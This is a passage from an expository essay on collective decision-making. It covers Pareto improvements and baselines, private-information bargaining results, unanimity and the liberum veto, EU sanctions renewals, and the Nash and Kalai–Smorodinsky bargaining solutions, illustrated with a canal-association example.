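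If the baseline is feasible and already Pareto efficient, no option can pass, by the definition of efficiency. So when a group updates its baseline after every decision, picking an efficient option rules out the alternatives it passed over. Suppose the canal association can choose D, worth (6,6,6), or E, worth (5,7,9), and picks D. With D as the new baseline, E fails because farm 1 would drop from 6 to 5. If the association had picked E, D would now fail because farms 2 and 3 would lose.

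Each improvement the group adopts raises the standard for later options. If the list of options is fixed, an option that failed before will still fail, and some that would have passed no longer do. A group that keeps adopting improvements will therefore run out of them unless new options appear or circumstances change.

A group may have no Pareto improvements left even when its situation is terrible. Amartya Sen (1970) wrote in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* that a society can be Pareto optimal and still be "perfectly disgusting". Some people can live in luxury while others nearly starve, as long as helping the starving would reduce the pleasures of the rich. Similarly, if stopping the fire of Rome would have upset Nero, letting him burn the city would have been Pareto optimal.

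If farm 1 had all the water, with a baseline of (10,0,0), the Pareto rule would forbid even an equal split worth (5,5,5).

An economist can answer Sen by saying that "efficient" was never supposed to mean "good". This is a fair defence of the concept of efficiency, but not of the Pareto rule, under which the association would keep (10,0,0).

Compensation might allow some option to pass the test. If farms 2 and 3 could pay farm 1 for some of its water and still be better off, the baseline would not be efficient once we included those payments among the options. But the starving people in Sen's example may have nothing to pay with.

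### Values that only their owners know

Even when the winners could afford to compensate the losers, the group needs to know how much each member stands to gain or lose. According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain without cost will always reach an efficient agreement. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that this result fails in large groups when each person's valuation is private.

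They consider a yes-or-no decision on which everyone has to agree. Each person privately knows what a "yes" is worth to her, which may be negative, and these values are independent of one another. Under mild conditions, the probability that the group says yes when it should tends to zero as the group grows. They also give an example in which the probability tends to zero even though everyone knows that "yes" is the efficient decision.

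Suppose 100 farms are considering a shared pump that costs $50,000, or $500 per farm. Each farm has an 80% chance of gaining $1,000 from the pump and a 20% chance of gaining nothing, and only the farm knows which. The pump is almost certainly worth building, since the farms' total gain will be about $80,000. The association asks all the farms what they would gain and bases the payments on their answers.

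1. A farm that gains nothing will not agree to pay anything, because it can veto the plan.
2. A farm that gains $1,000 can avoid paying if it claims to gain nothing.
3. The farm has a reason to be honest only because its lie might stop the pump. If honesty raises the chance of getting the pump by 10 percentage points, it is worth $100 to the farm. On average, then, the farm will pay at most $100.
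4. With 100 farms, one report can change the chance of building by at most about 10 percentage points, whatever decision rule the association uses. The association reaches this maximum if it builds only when at least 80 farms report a gain. The count is likely to be near 80, so a single report has the best chance of tipping the balance.
5. About 80 farms pay up to $100 each on average, which brings in $8,000. This is enough to build a $50,000 pump at most 16% of the time.

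With 10,000 farms and the same cost per farm, one report can change the chance by only about one percentage point. The farms would then contribute about $80,000 on average towards the $5 million cost, so the association could build the pump at most 1.6% of the time. It needs a hundred times as much money as it would with 100 farms, but can raise only ten times as much.

The result therefore depends on how fast the cost grows with the size of the group. In *Strength in Numbers*, Xi and Xie (2021) note that Mailath and Postlewaite assume a cost proportional to group size. Xi and Xie show that, with independent values, the money a group can collect grows with the square root of the number of people in it. The probability of going ahead tends to zero if the cost grows faster than that, and can tend to one if it grows more slowly. The 10,000 farms could raise enough for a $50,000 pump that could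 serve them all.

Xi and Xie also describe a trade-off below this boundary. If the group almost always builds, nobody's report matters and nobody wants to pay, but if it rarely builds, it loses most of the benefit. They propose building when the reported values add up to at least their expected total minus a margin. The margin has to grow slightly faster than the square root of n, so that the group is very likely to build but individual reports still have enough influence to bring in the money.

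Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, reach a similar conclusion for a wider range of cases. They study groups considering changes that would benefit some members and hurt others. Members who would gain have a reason to understate their gains to pay less, and those who would lose have a reason to exaggerate their losses to receive more. As the group grows, each report has less effect on the decision, so people risk less by lying.

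Lehrer and Neeman prove that the decision and the payments then settle at fixed levels, whatever anyone reports. A group cannot aim fixed payments at the people who lose, and it cannot afford to compensate everybody. Some losers will go uncompensated and use their veto, so the group stays with the status quo. The theorem applies to anonymous rules, under which the decision depends on how many people report each value but not on who they are. Lehrer and Neeman think their result helps explain why the owners of American oil fields took so long to agree on joint management.

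Correlated values can help the group, but only if the correlation is strong enough. In Lehrer and Neeman's model, it helps if all members gain or lose together, because the group can check any report against the others, but not if people's values resemble those of their neighbours and are almost independent of everyone else's. A group can also act efficiently, Xi and Xie note, if whoever designs the rule knows exactly how everyone's values are correlated, but this is hard to know for thousands of people.

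*Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) studies a profit-maximising firm that can provide a public good and guards against the worst cases first. Each person values the good at either a high or a low amount, with no assumption about how likely each is, and nobody may end up worse off by taking part. When more than enough people have high values to justify providing the good, no single report changes the efficient decision, so the firm cannot charge those people more than the others. To raise money, it has to threaten not to provide the good even when it is worth providing.

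Suppose the low value is zero, and the good is worth its cost if more than half the people have high values. By Kambhampati's formula, if 90 out of 100 people have high values, the firm provides the good less than 0.1% of the time. A group that wanted to benefit its members might do better than a firm that wants a profit, but it would have the same difficulty collecting the money.

These results matter less for small groups. Three farmers who can see each other's fields may know quite well what a new canal would be worth to each of them. In a country of millions, an improvement could be possible in principle for years without anyone being able to work out the payments it requires.

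### One person with several standards

A single person can be in the same position as a divided group. Under Bewley's inertia assumption, she stays at the status quo unless some alternative is better under every probability distribution she considers.

Suppose a person thinks the probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.5, and she declines any bet that has a negative expected value anywhere in that range. Someone offers her a bet that wins $10 if it rains and loses $5 if it doesn't. The bet has a positive expected value only if the probability is above one third. It is worth −$2 at 0.2 and $2.50 at 0.5, so she declines. She would also decline the other side of the bet, which is worth $2 at 0.2 and −$2.50 at 0.5. Someone with a single probability for rain would be willing to take at least one side. She does nothing because the two ends of her range are like opposed stakeholders, with each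 side of the bet making one of them worse off.

Here the number of opinions matters less than their spread. The bet's expected value rises with the probability of rain, so a bet that passes at both 0.2 and 0.5 also passes at every probability in between. She could consult a hundred more experts whose estimates lie within that range without making any bet harder to accept, but a single expert who puts the probability at 0.05 could rule out many bets.

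In *Rational choice with status quo bias*, Masatlioglu and Ok (2005) model a conflict that can be between criteria instead of probabilities. Without a status quo, a person chooses the option with the highest overall utility, as in standard theory. With one, she considers only the options that beat it on all her criteria, and picks the best of those. If there are none, she keeps the status quo.

Suppose a worker rates jobs by pay and free time, and her overall utility is the sum of the two ratings. One job rates 9 for pay and 4 for free time, and another rates 6 for both. If she has no job, she takes the first, which has the higher total. If she already has a job that rates 5 for both, she takes the second, because the first would give her less free time than she has now. If the first is the only offer, she keeps her present job, even though its total is 10 and the offer's is 13.

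*A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) describes this kind of behaviour more generally as utility maximisation under a psychological constraint. What a person already has limits the options she will consider, and she chooses the best of those.

These models try to explain a real pattern. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, found in a series of experiments that people stick with the status quo disproportionately often. They also found a substantial status quo bias in university staff's choices of health plans and retirement programmes.

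A model can explain this behaviour without showing that it is wise. A farmer can object that the association has no right to impose a loss on the farm, but a criterion such as free time is not a person and cannot be wronged. Letting one criterion block a choice therefore needs a different justification, such as the difficulty of comparing very different goods. Someone who can say how much free time she would give up for a higher salary has little reason to let either one block a choice.

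### The paralysis argument

A moral rule against causing harm can also condemn almost every action. Many people accept a constraint against doing harm. Unruh (2023) defines this constraint in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* as the view that, if all else is equal, we have more reason to avoid doing harm than to avoid letting it happen. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The paralysis argument* that this view implies we should try to do as little as possible in our lives.

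Their argument begins with the indirect effects of ordinary behaviour. Someone who drives to the shops slightly changes the timing of other people's days. This may affect when a couple conceives a child, and therefore which child they have. That child and any descendants will help some people and hurt others. Over centuries, a trip to the shops may lead to many deaths and prevent many others.

According to the central passage, which the blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) quotes, we have no more reason to expect benefits than harms among these indirect effects. But on the view in question, reasons against doing harm are weightier than reasons to benefit people, so the harms count for more. Suppose a trip to buy milk leads to 1,000 harms and 1,000 benefits of the same size, and harms count double. The balance is 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000, which easily outweighs the value of having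 the milk. Almost anything else we do has similar effects, so on this view we should do as little as possible.

This resembles the problem of numbers. If everyone whom an action eventually affects is a stakeholder, n is enormous and the chance of harming nobody is almost zero. But the constraint against doing harm is weaker than the Pareto rule, because a large enough benefit can justify a harm under it. The paralysis argument requires only that harms count somewhat more than benefits, as long as there are enough of both.

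One reply is that staying at home changes the future too. If the driver doesn't go out, the traffic will be slightly different and different children will be born. This is true, but a defender of the constraint normally distinguishes the harms we do from those we allow. If she counts the effects of staying at home as harms she does, she gives up much of that distinction. If she doesn't, staying at home is still the better option under the constraint.

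A second reply is that many of the later harms depend on other people's free choices. If a man born because of the trip commits a murder, he is responsible for it and the driver isn't. But this reply doesn't cover all the harms, because the trip could also lead to accidents and the spread of disease without anyone choosing to hurt anybody.

We could also judge actions by the prospects they give each person. Before the trip, nobody can expect to lose from its distant effects, since each person is as likely to benefit as to suffer. On this view the driver has not wronged anyone, even if some people end up worse off. But the same reasoning seems to permit pressing a button that kills one randomly chosen person and saves another. Pressing it doesn't worsen anyone's chances of survival, yet many people who accept the constraint would say that we mustn't do it. They would need to explain why driving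 is different, perhaps because the driver cannot foresee any particular death.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty to benefit people in the long run. Suppose an action aimed at improving the distant future is expected to bring three benefits for every harm. Even if harms count double, the balance is 3 − 2 = 1, so the action is better than doing nothing. An ordinary trip to the shops doesn't meet this standard, which is why the duty is so demanding. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, this leaves people who reject consequentialism (the view that only outcomes matter morally) with three options: stay paralysed, change some core part of their moral view, or join consequentialists in trying to improve the long-run future.

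The last of these is not open to someone who applies the Pareto rule to everyone an action will eventually affect. Under that rule, a benefit to one person cannot make up for a harm to another, so three benefits for every harm would be no better than one benefit for every harm.

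## What happens when groups decide by unanimity

Few groups try to avoid harming anyone their actions affect, but many protect their own members by giving each a veto. This is as close as real institutions usually come to the Pareto rule. Under unanimity, however, a single vote against an option defeats it, even if the option would harm no one.

People sometimes vote against a change that would benefit them. Suppose the canal association, still at (5,5,5), votes on option D, worth (6,6,6). Farm 1 may vote no in the hope that the others will then propose an option worth (7, 5.5, 5.5). Its vote blocks D, even though D is a Pareto improvement. People also vote for changes that hurt them. Farm 3 might support A, which lowers its payoff by a point, because farm 1 has promised to back a new road next year, or because its owner thinks the others need the water more. A village downstream that has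 no vote cannot stop a plan that dries up its wells, even if every farm considers the village a stakeholder.

A unanimity rule also lets each voter choose her own baseline. The association can set (5,5,5) as the baseline in a Pareto rule, but it cannot make a farmer use that baseline when she votes. She will compare the proposal with what she expects to happen if the vote fails, and she may expect a better offer.

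### Buchanan and Tullock's cost curves

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. They imagined a self-interested person who chooses the voting rule before she knows which side of future issues she will be on. She expects two kinds of cost:

- External costs are her losses from decisions that go against her interests. They are highest if any one member can act for the whole group. They fall to zero under unanimity, because she can veto anything that would hurt her.
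- Decision costs are the time and effort that go into reaching agreement. They rise with the number of people who must consent, because each of them can hold out for concessions.

Someone choosing a voting rule should pick the threshold that minimizes the sum of external costs and decision costs. For example, in a group of ten that requires k votes, the external costs might be (10 − k)² and the decision costs k²/2.

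| Votes required | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 0.5 | 81.5 |
| 6 | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| 7 | 9 | 24.5 | 33.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| 9 | 1 | 40.5 | 41.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The best threshold is seven votes. Going from nine votes to ten reduces external costs by only 1, since few plans that nine people support will hurt the tenth person, but raises decision costs by 9.5. If bad decisions did four times as much damage, the best threshold would rise to nine.

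The argument for stopping short of unanimity depends on the shapes of the curves. If external costs were 12(10 − k), they would fall by 12 with every extra vote, including the last one. Total costs would be 52.5 at nine votes and 50 at ten, so unanimity would be best. Buchanan and Tullock thought that decisions with potentially high external costs should need more consent than others, and sometimes everyone's.

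If agreement took no time or effort, unanimity would always be best, because the group would adopt every Pareto improvement and nothing else. *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2013) discusses Guttman's (1998) objection that unanimity would block a project that brings large benefits to most people and a small loss to a few, even though someone who might end up in any position would want it to go ahead. Miller and Vanberg reply that the winners could compensate the losers and still gain. Option B leaves farm 1 one point worse off and each of the other farms four points better off, so the others could easily make up its loss if they have some way to pay. But they also need to know how much to pay, and Mailath and Postlewaite proved that this can be impossible in large groups when valuations are private.

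The external-cost curve also omits what Rae called utility drift, such as the canal silting up while the association argues. The curve reaches zero at unanimity because it includes only harm from the group's decisions.

### Bargaining experiments

Unanimity could raise decision costs just because there are more people to satisfy. Suppose a proposer makes an offer to two other people, each of whom independently has an 85% chance of accepting. If both must accept, the offer passes 72% of the time. If one acceptance is enough, it passes 98% of the time. Buchanan and Tullock also expected each person to become more stubborn once she had a veto. But people might instead accept a mediocre offer to avoid being the one who blocks it.

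Miller and Vanberg tested this with 48 Oxford students, half playing under majority rule and half under unanimity. The students played 15 periods in groups of three, and the groups changed after each period. Each group had £20 to divide, and the sum shrank by 10% whenever a proposal failed. In each round, all three members proposed a division and voted on every proposal, and then the computer randomly picked one proposal to count. The experimenters paid everyone for one randomly chosen period.

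In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, although Miller and Vanberg warn that their test may overstate its significance because it treats the votes as independent.

Individual votes support the idea that vetoes make people tougher. If a proposal fails, £18 remains, and each member can expect an average of £6, or 30% of the original £20. A player who cares only about money should therefore accept anything above 30%. People rejected offers near this level 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. When offered more than 31%, about 90% of people accepted under either rule.

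Miller and Vanberg suggest that under majority rule, someone who rejects an offer risks getting nothing from the next one. Under unanimity she can't be left out, so waiting is less risky. Waiting raised offers only slightly, though. In the 22 cases where someone under unanimity voted against the proposal that counted, she rejected an average of 28% of the pot and was offered an average of 32% in the next round. Because the pot had shrunk, the average offer rose from £5.60 to about £5.76.

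The extra delay also cost little. A failed round cost the group £2, so with failure rates of 30% and 13%, the group's expected first-round loss was 60p under unanimity and 26p under majority rule, a difference of about 11p per person. But under majority rule, more than three quarters of the proposals in the last ten periods gave one member nothing, so a player had roughly a one-in-four chance of being left out. Someone who didn't know her role in advance might give up 11p to avoid that risk. The experiment supports Buchanan and Tullock's claim that decision costs rise with the threshold, but it doesn't show that the best threshold for these groups was below unanimity.

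It also can't show how well people use a veto to block harmful proposals. Nobody could receive less than zero, so every proposal was a Pareto improvement on ending with no agreement. In a real committee, some proposals would hurt people, and the purpose of a veto is to block them.

Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, studied what happens when only one member of a three-member committee has a veto. After a failed proposal, the money shrank by 50% in "urgent" committees and by 5% in "non-urgent" ones, according to *Dissertation abstract: Essays on veto bargaining games*. Committees with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus than those without one. The other members were much more willing to compromise than the veto player, who got a larger share whether or not she made the proposal. Under unanimity every member has the same veto, so no one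 gets this advantage unless some members can bear a failure more easily than others.

Buchanan and Tullock also expected unanimous agreement to be especially hard to reach in large groups. A follow-up experiment, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014), found more delay both in larger groups and under unanimity, but the effect of unanimity was no stronger in the larger groups. This does not contradict Mailath and Postlewaite, because the students knew exactly how much money they were bargaining over.

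In those games people could delay only by voting no. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, a newer experiment, members could talk before each proposal, but every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end before anyone could propose. If it did, they received fixed payments that added up to less than the money they could have divided. Groups talked longer under unanimity than under majority rule.

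A group sometimes gains by waiting, and then it is wrong to treat delay as waste, as the discussion so far has done. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) examines bargaining over a sum that may grow. Suppose three people can divide £20 today or £24 tomorrow, and each expects £8 if they wait. Under majority rule, today's proposer can give one person £8 and keep £12. Both vote yes, the third person gets nothing, and the group loses the extra £4. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to give £8 to each of the others. That would leave her with £4, less than the £8 she expects from waiting, so she prefers to wait. The paper calls the majority's mistake "unjustified agreement". A researcher who only counted rounds would rank majority rule higher here because it is faster.

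### The liberum veto

From the mid-17th century to the late 18th, any deputy in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, could end the session by calling out "Nie pozwalam!" ("I do not allow!"). This *liberum veto*, Latin for "free veto", also cancelled every law the session had already passed. It was based on the idea that all noblemen were equal, so every measure needed their unanimous consent. Historians usually credit Władysław Siciński with using it first, in 1652.

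The Sejm met about 150 times between 1573 and 1763, and about a third of these sessions produced no legislation, mostly because of the veto. Failures became much more common towards the end of this period. Under Augustus II, who died in 1733, ten of 18 sessions passed nothing. During the thirty-year reign of his son Augustus III, only one session passed any laws.

The veto was far more destructive than the Pareto rule would have been. If a session had passed ten laws and a deputy objected to one, he could stop it only by cancelling the other nine too. A group that applied the Pareto rule to each law separately would have kept those nine, provided they harmed nobody. The veto also gave a deputy who wanted a favour a stronger threat, because his colleagues stood to lose the whole session's work.

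Many historians consider the veto a major cause of the Commonwealth's decline, particularly in the 18th century, when foreign powers bribed deputies to use it. Others see it more as a symptom of a state in which the king was weak and a few great landowning families controlled many of the deputies. Some historians have speculated that Siciński cast the first veto on the orders of Janusz Radziwiłł, a powerful magnate, but the historian Henryk Wisner pointed out that there is no evidence for this. The timing gives some support to the view that the veto was a symptom, because the Sejm had sought consensus for generations before 1652 and still managed to legislate. The need for consent therefore can't explain the later paralysis by itself.

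Bribery is a problem for the Pareto rule too. If a foreign ambassador pays a deputy to block a tax, the deputy loses the bribe when the tax passes. The tax leaves him worse off than a forecast that includes the bribe, so it fails the Pareto test as well as the vote. To avoid this, a group would have to exclude such payments from the baseline, much as Nozick's treatment of threats would exclude farm 1's blockade.

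The number of failed sessions is good evidence of deadlock, but we can learn little from it about the laws that failed. Some would have paid for an army that the country badly needed. Others might have harmed the deputy who objected by strengthening the king or a rival family, and the Pareto rule requires blocking such laws. The count also omits laws that nobody proposed because everyone expected a veto. Since only nobles could vote, the laws that did pass could harm the peasants, who were most of the population.

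The constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished the veto, but Russia invaded the following year and the neighbouring powers soon divided what remained of the country. Historians therefore have no long period of majority rule to compare with the veto years. Before 1791, deputies could already get round the veto by forming a confederation, an association of nobles under which the Sejm decided by majority.

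### European sanctions on Russia

The European Union also got around its own unanimity rule. In 2022 it froze the reserves that Russia's central bank held in the EU, most of them at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. Every six months, all 27 member states had to agree to renew the freeze. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes concern by late 2025 that one country would veto a renewal and force the EU to return the assets to Russia. NV's *EU freezes Russian central bank assets indefinitely* (2025), citing Reuters, put the sum at €210 billion and named Hungary and Slovakia as the countries that might veto.

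When a measure has to be renewed, the baseline remains the situation before it was adopted, even after the measure has become normal. The freeze had been in place for more than three years, but doing nothing still meant ending it. A government that disliked the freeze could therefore end it without persuading anyone. As in Barry's railway compartment, the outcome depended on which side needed everyone's consent.

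On 12 December 2025 the EU reversed this default. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) bans any transfer of the central bank's assets and has no expiry date. The Commission must review it by 31 December 2026 and every twelve months after that, but the ban doesn't lapse if the review leads to nothing. It is supposed to end when three conditions hold:

1. Russia has stopped its war against Ukraine.
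2. Russia has paid enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without economic or financial harm to the EU.
3. Russia's actions no longer pose a serious risk of severe difficulties for the EU's economy.

The Council can end the ban only by amending the regulation on a proposal from the Commission. According to Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, this takes a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 countries, with 65% of the EU's population. One country used to be able to end the freeze by refusing to renew it, but now four countries with more than 35% of the population can keep it in place by refusing to end it. Nobody's interests had to change, because the only difference is what happens when the Council fails to agree.

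Hungary could have vetoed the change under the usual sanctions procedure. The EU instead used Article 122, an emergency treaty clause for economic difficulties that requires only a qualified majority. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called the step unlawful. Belgium voted for the regulation but reportedly joined Italy, Bulgaria and Malta in a statement that the decision should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), a legal critique, argued that the freeze was really foreign policy and exceeded the EU's treaty powers.

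These objections apply beyond this one set of assets. If a majority can choose a procedure that removes the veto, the veto protects a country only as long as the majority tolerates it. Kreilinger also warns that countries that opposed the move may respond by vetoing other decisions that still need unanimity. Avoiding one deadlock may then lead to several others in the EU.

Other sanctions still lapse unless everyone agrees to renew them. In 2026 the Council extended the economic sanctions until 31 July 2027 (EEAS, *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine*, 2026). This was the first extension for twelve months instead of six, according to Reform.news' *European Union Extends Russia Sanctions by One Year* (2026). The longer term halves the opportunities for a veto, but the sanctions still expire if the Council does nothing. Андрійко (2026) reports in *Євросоюз зберіг санкційний курс щодо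 РФ* that Hungary and other countries had repeatedly used the renewals to bargain. The new term should make that harder.

Despite the veto, EU member states adopted 20 packages of sanctions between February 2022 and June 2026, and a 21st on 23 July, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026). The freeze on the reserves also never lapsed. So the case is better evidence that a veto gives its holder leverage than that it causes deadlock. The number of packages doesn't show what the members dropped from them to get everyone's consent.

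Outsiders find it just as hard to tell whether a government's objection reflects a real loss. A country that depends on Russian energy may sincerely expect sanctions to hurt it, and the Pareto rule would then support its veto. Another might have little to lose and threaten a veto to win concessions on something else. Both cast the same vote, so no one can tell from a record of vetoes how many blocked proposals would have been improvements for everyone.

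The Russian central bank is now challenging the new default in court. *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, reports that in October 2026 an EU court allowed 12 member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief to take part in the case. Euroclear held €202 billion of sanctioned Russian assets at the end of June, according to Mediafax's *Rusia amenință UE cu acțiuni în instanță*. The outcome also matters for Ukraine's recovery and defence, because Ukraine has to repay a €90 billion EU loan only once it receives reparations from Russia, and the EU reserves the right to use the assets for the repayment. If the court annuls the ban, the reserves may again depend on sanctions that a single government can allow to expire.

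## How the fallback shapes the bargain

When several options pass the Pareto test, the baseline can also influence which one a group chooses. Suppose the canal association must pick either D, worth (6,6,6), or E, worth (5,7,9). It multiplies the farms' gains over the baseline and takes the option with the larger product. Against a baseline of (5,5,5), the gains are (1,1,1) under D and (0,2,4) under E, so D wins by 1 to 0. If the baseline is instead a forecast that silt will bring every farm down to 3, the gains are (3,3,3) and (2,4,6), and E wins by 48 to 27. Both options pass the Pareto test against either baseline.

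### Nash's solution

The product rule comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining problems. A bargaining problem consists of the set S of utilities that the parties can reach together and the disagreement point d, which lists what each party gets without an agreement. S normally includes lotteries, so the parties can also reach any average of two outcomes. Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, use the same framework to score algorithms that search for compromises. They also require that some outcome in S give every party at least its disagreement utility.

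Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), looked for a rule that would select one outcome from every such problem. He imposed four conditions:

- **Efficiency.** No feasible outcome is a Pareto improvement on the selected one.
- **Symmetry.** If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they receive the same utility.
- **Invariance.** Changing the units or the zero point of someone's utility scale does not change the selected outcome.
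- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some of the outcomes that the rule did not select become unavailable, the selection stays the same.

Only one rule satisfies all four. Among the outcomes that leave nobody below d, it selects the one that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).

Nash dealt with two parties, but the proof works for any number n. We take the outcome with the largest product of gains over the fallback, and choose units so that the fallback is worth 0 and this outcome is worth 1 to everyone. No feasible outcome can then have a total above n, because mixing in a small chance of it would raise the product above 1. We then add every outcome whose total is n or less. The parties' positions in this larger problem are interchangeable, so efficiency and symmetry give each of them 1. By independence, removing the added outcomes does not change the selection,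 and by invariance the same outcome is selected in the original units.

Unlike a weighted sum, the product lets us rank options without deciding how to compare people's scales. Multiplying all of farm 3's utilities by ten multiplies every option's product by ten, so the options' order stays the same.

Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that replacing Nash's efficiency condition with individual rationality, the requirement that everyone does better than at the fallback, gives the same solution. So a group that insists on this requirement and accepts Nash's other three conditions will also reach an efficient outcome.

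None of the three canal routes, A, B and C, is a Pareto improvement on the no-op's (5,5,5), but some lotteries over them raise every farm's expected utility. The lottery with the largest product of utility gains can be found by weighting the utilities of farms 1, 2 and 3 by 8, 5 and 7. The weighted sum is 140 for each route, and therefore for every lottery over them, compared with 100 for the no-op. The farms' weighted gains therefore always add up to 40, and their product is largest when they are equal, at 13.33 each. Dividing by the weights gives utility gains of 1.67, 2.67 and 1.90, so the farms' expected utilities are (6.67, 7.67, 6.90). The association can achieve this by choosing A with probability 8/21, B with 9/21 and C with 4/21.

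Some parties may deserve more weight than others. The asymmetric version of the formula raises each gain to a power pᵢ, where the powers add up to 1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply this version to moral theories, using a person's confidence in each theory as its power. Listing a theory twice and dividing the confidence between the copies makes no difference, because xᵃ × xᵇ = xᵃ⁺ᵇ. In one of their examples, two theories value three options at (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and the fallback is (0, 0). The formula selects the compromise, (0.7, 0.7), outright unless the person has more than 70% confidence in one of the theories.

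A stakeholder who doesn't care what happens gains zero from every option, so the product of gains is always zero and the formula ranks all options equally. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, lists this as a defect when the stakeholders are moral theories, since someone might have a little confidence in a theory on which all outcomes are equally good. The Pareto rule avoids this problem because an indifferent stakeholder never loses.

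### How much the fallback matters

Suppose the farms can pay each other in something they all value equally, so that the payer loses exactly as many points as the recipient gains. Economists call this transferable utility. The farms should now choose B, which has the largest total, and divide its 22 points among themselves. Nash's solution gives each farm its fallback plus an equal share of the remaining points. With a fallback of (5,5,5), 7 points remain and each farm ends up with 7.33.

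Now suppose farm 1 finds another source of water that would keep it at 8 without an agreement. The fallbacks add up to 18, which leaves 4 points to share, and the split becomes (9.33, 6.33, 6.33). If farm 1 instead found a way to lower each of the other two farms' fallbacks to 2, the fallbacks would add up to 9, and farm 1 would receive 5 plus a third of the remaining 13, which is again 9.33. So farm 1 gains as much by lowering each of the others' fallbacks by three points as by raising its own by three.

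The reason is easier to see if we write farm i's share as

uᵢ = T/n + (dᵢ − d̄),

where T is the total and d̄ is the average fallback. Only a farm's lead over the average matters. The new water source raises farm 1's fallback by 3 and the average by 1, while the damage to the others lowers the average by 2. Either way, farm 1's lead grows by 2. If silt lowers all three fallbacks equally, nobody's share changes.

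Without payments between the farms, these neat equivalences disappear. The table compares the two cases.

| Fallback | Lottery over A, B and C | Division of 22 points |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 5) | (6.67, 7.67, 6.90) | (7.33, 7.33, 7.33) |
| (3, 3, 3) | (6.33, 8.33, 6.81) | (7.33, 7.33, 7.33) |
| (8, 5, 5) | (8.55, 6.22, 5.78) | (9.33, 6.33, 6.33) |
| (5, 2, 2) | (8.17, 7.07, 5.62) | (9.33, 6.33, 6.33) |

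With lotteries, farm 1 does somewhat better by improving its own position than by damaging the others. Silt also has an effect, because farm 2 gains from the change of baseline and the other two lose.

When there are only two options, the choice of fallback can decide the outcome. Greaves describes someone who is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than abstaining, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. If her fallback is the random dictator point, no lottery is better according to both theories, so she should eat meat with 90% probability. The anti-utopia point gives the same answer. If her fallback is to do nothing, which here means not eating meat, she is already at the best outcome according to the theory that condemns meat. No alternative is then a Pareto improvement, so she should abstain. Neither answer depends on how serious the wrong would be.

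### A different solution, and a common feature

Nash's independence condition is the most controversial of the four. Suppose farms 1 and 2 have a fallback of (0, 0). Their best outcomes form a frontier of two lines, one from (0, 10) to (7.5, 7.5) and one from there to (10, 0). Nash's solution is (7.5, 7.5). A new sluice moves the frontier out to a single line from (0, 10) to (10, 7). Whatever farm 1 receives, farm 2 can now have at least as much as before, and usually more. Yet Nash's solution moves to (10, 7), which leaves farm 2 worse off.

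Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, found a different set of four conditions that also leads to a unique solution for two parties. They replaced independence with a requirement that rules out results like farm 2's loss. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could make without pushing the other below its fallback. In the example, both farms could gain up to 10, so they get equal amounts, and the sluice raises each farm's amount from 7.5 to 7.69.

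The disagreement point still affects the outcome when the parties switch to a different solution. If farm 1's fallback rises to 2 after the sluice is in place, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution becomes (8.37, 7.49). William Thomson studied how solutions respond to such changes in *Monotonicity of Bargaining Solutions with Respect to the Disagreement Point* (1987). His basic condition is that a party should not end up with less when its fallback improves and nothing else changes. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both satisfy this condition, which gives every party a reason to improve its fallback before the talks begin.

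A stronger condition adds that nobody else should benefit, and Nash's solution can violate it when there are three or more parties. Suppose the farms are choosing a lottery and farm 1's fallback rises from 8 to 8.5. The solution moves from (8.55, 6.22, 5.78) to (8.64, 6.58, 5.42). Farms 1 and 2 both gain because the association shifts probability from C to A, which they both prefer, while farm 3 loses. A farm may therefore welcome an improvement in a neighbour's fallback if they have similar preferences.

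### Delay or breakdown

"No agreement" can mean that the parties are still arguing or that they have given up. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky examined the difference in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986). In their models, two parties take turns making offers. If the parties want to settle because delay leaves them worse off, the right disagreement point is what they receive while the dispute continues. If they want to settle because the talks might collapse, it is what they receive after the collapse.

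Suppose two farms can split 20 points a year if they agree, and each gets 5 a year while they argue. Farm 1 could also leave for good and get 8 a year elsewhere, in which case farm 2 would stay at 5.

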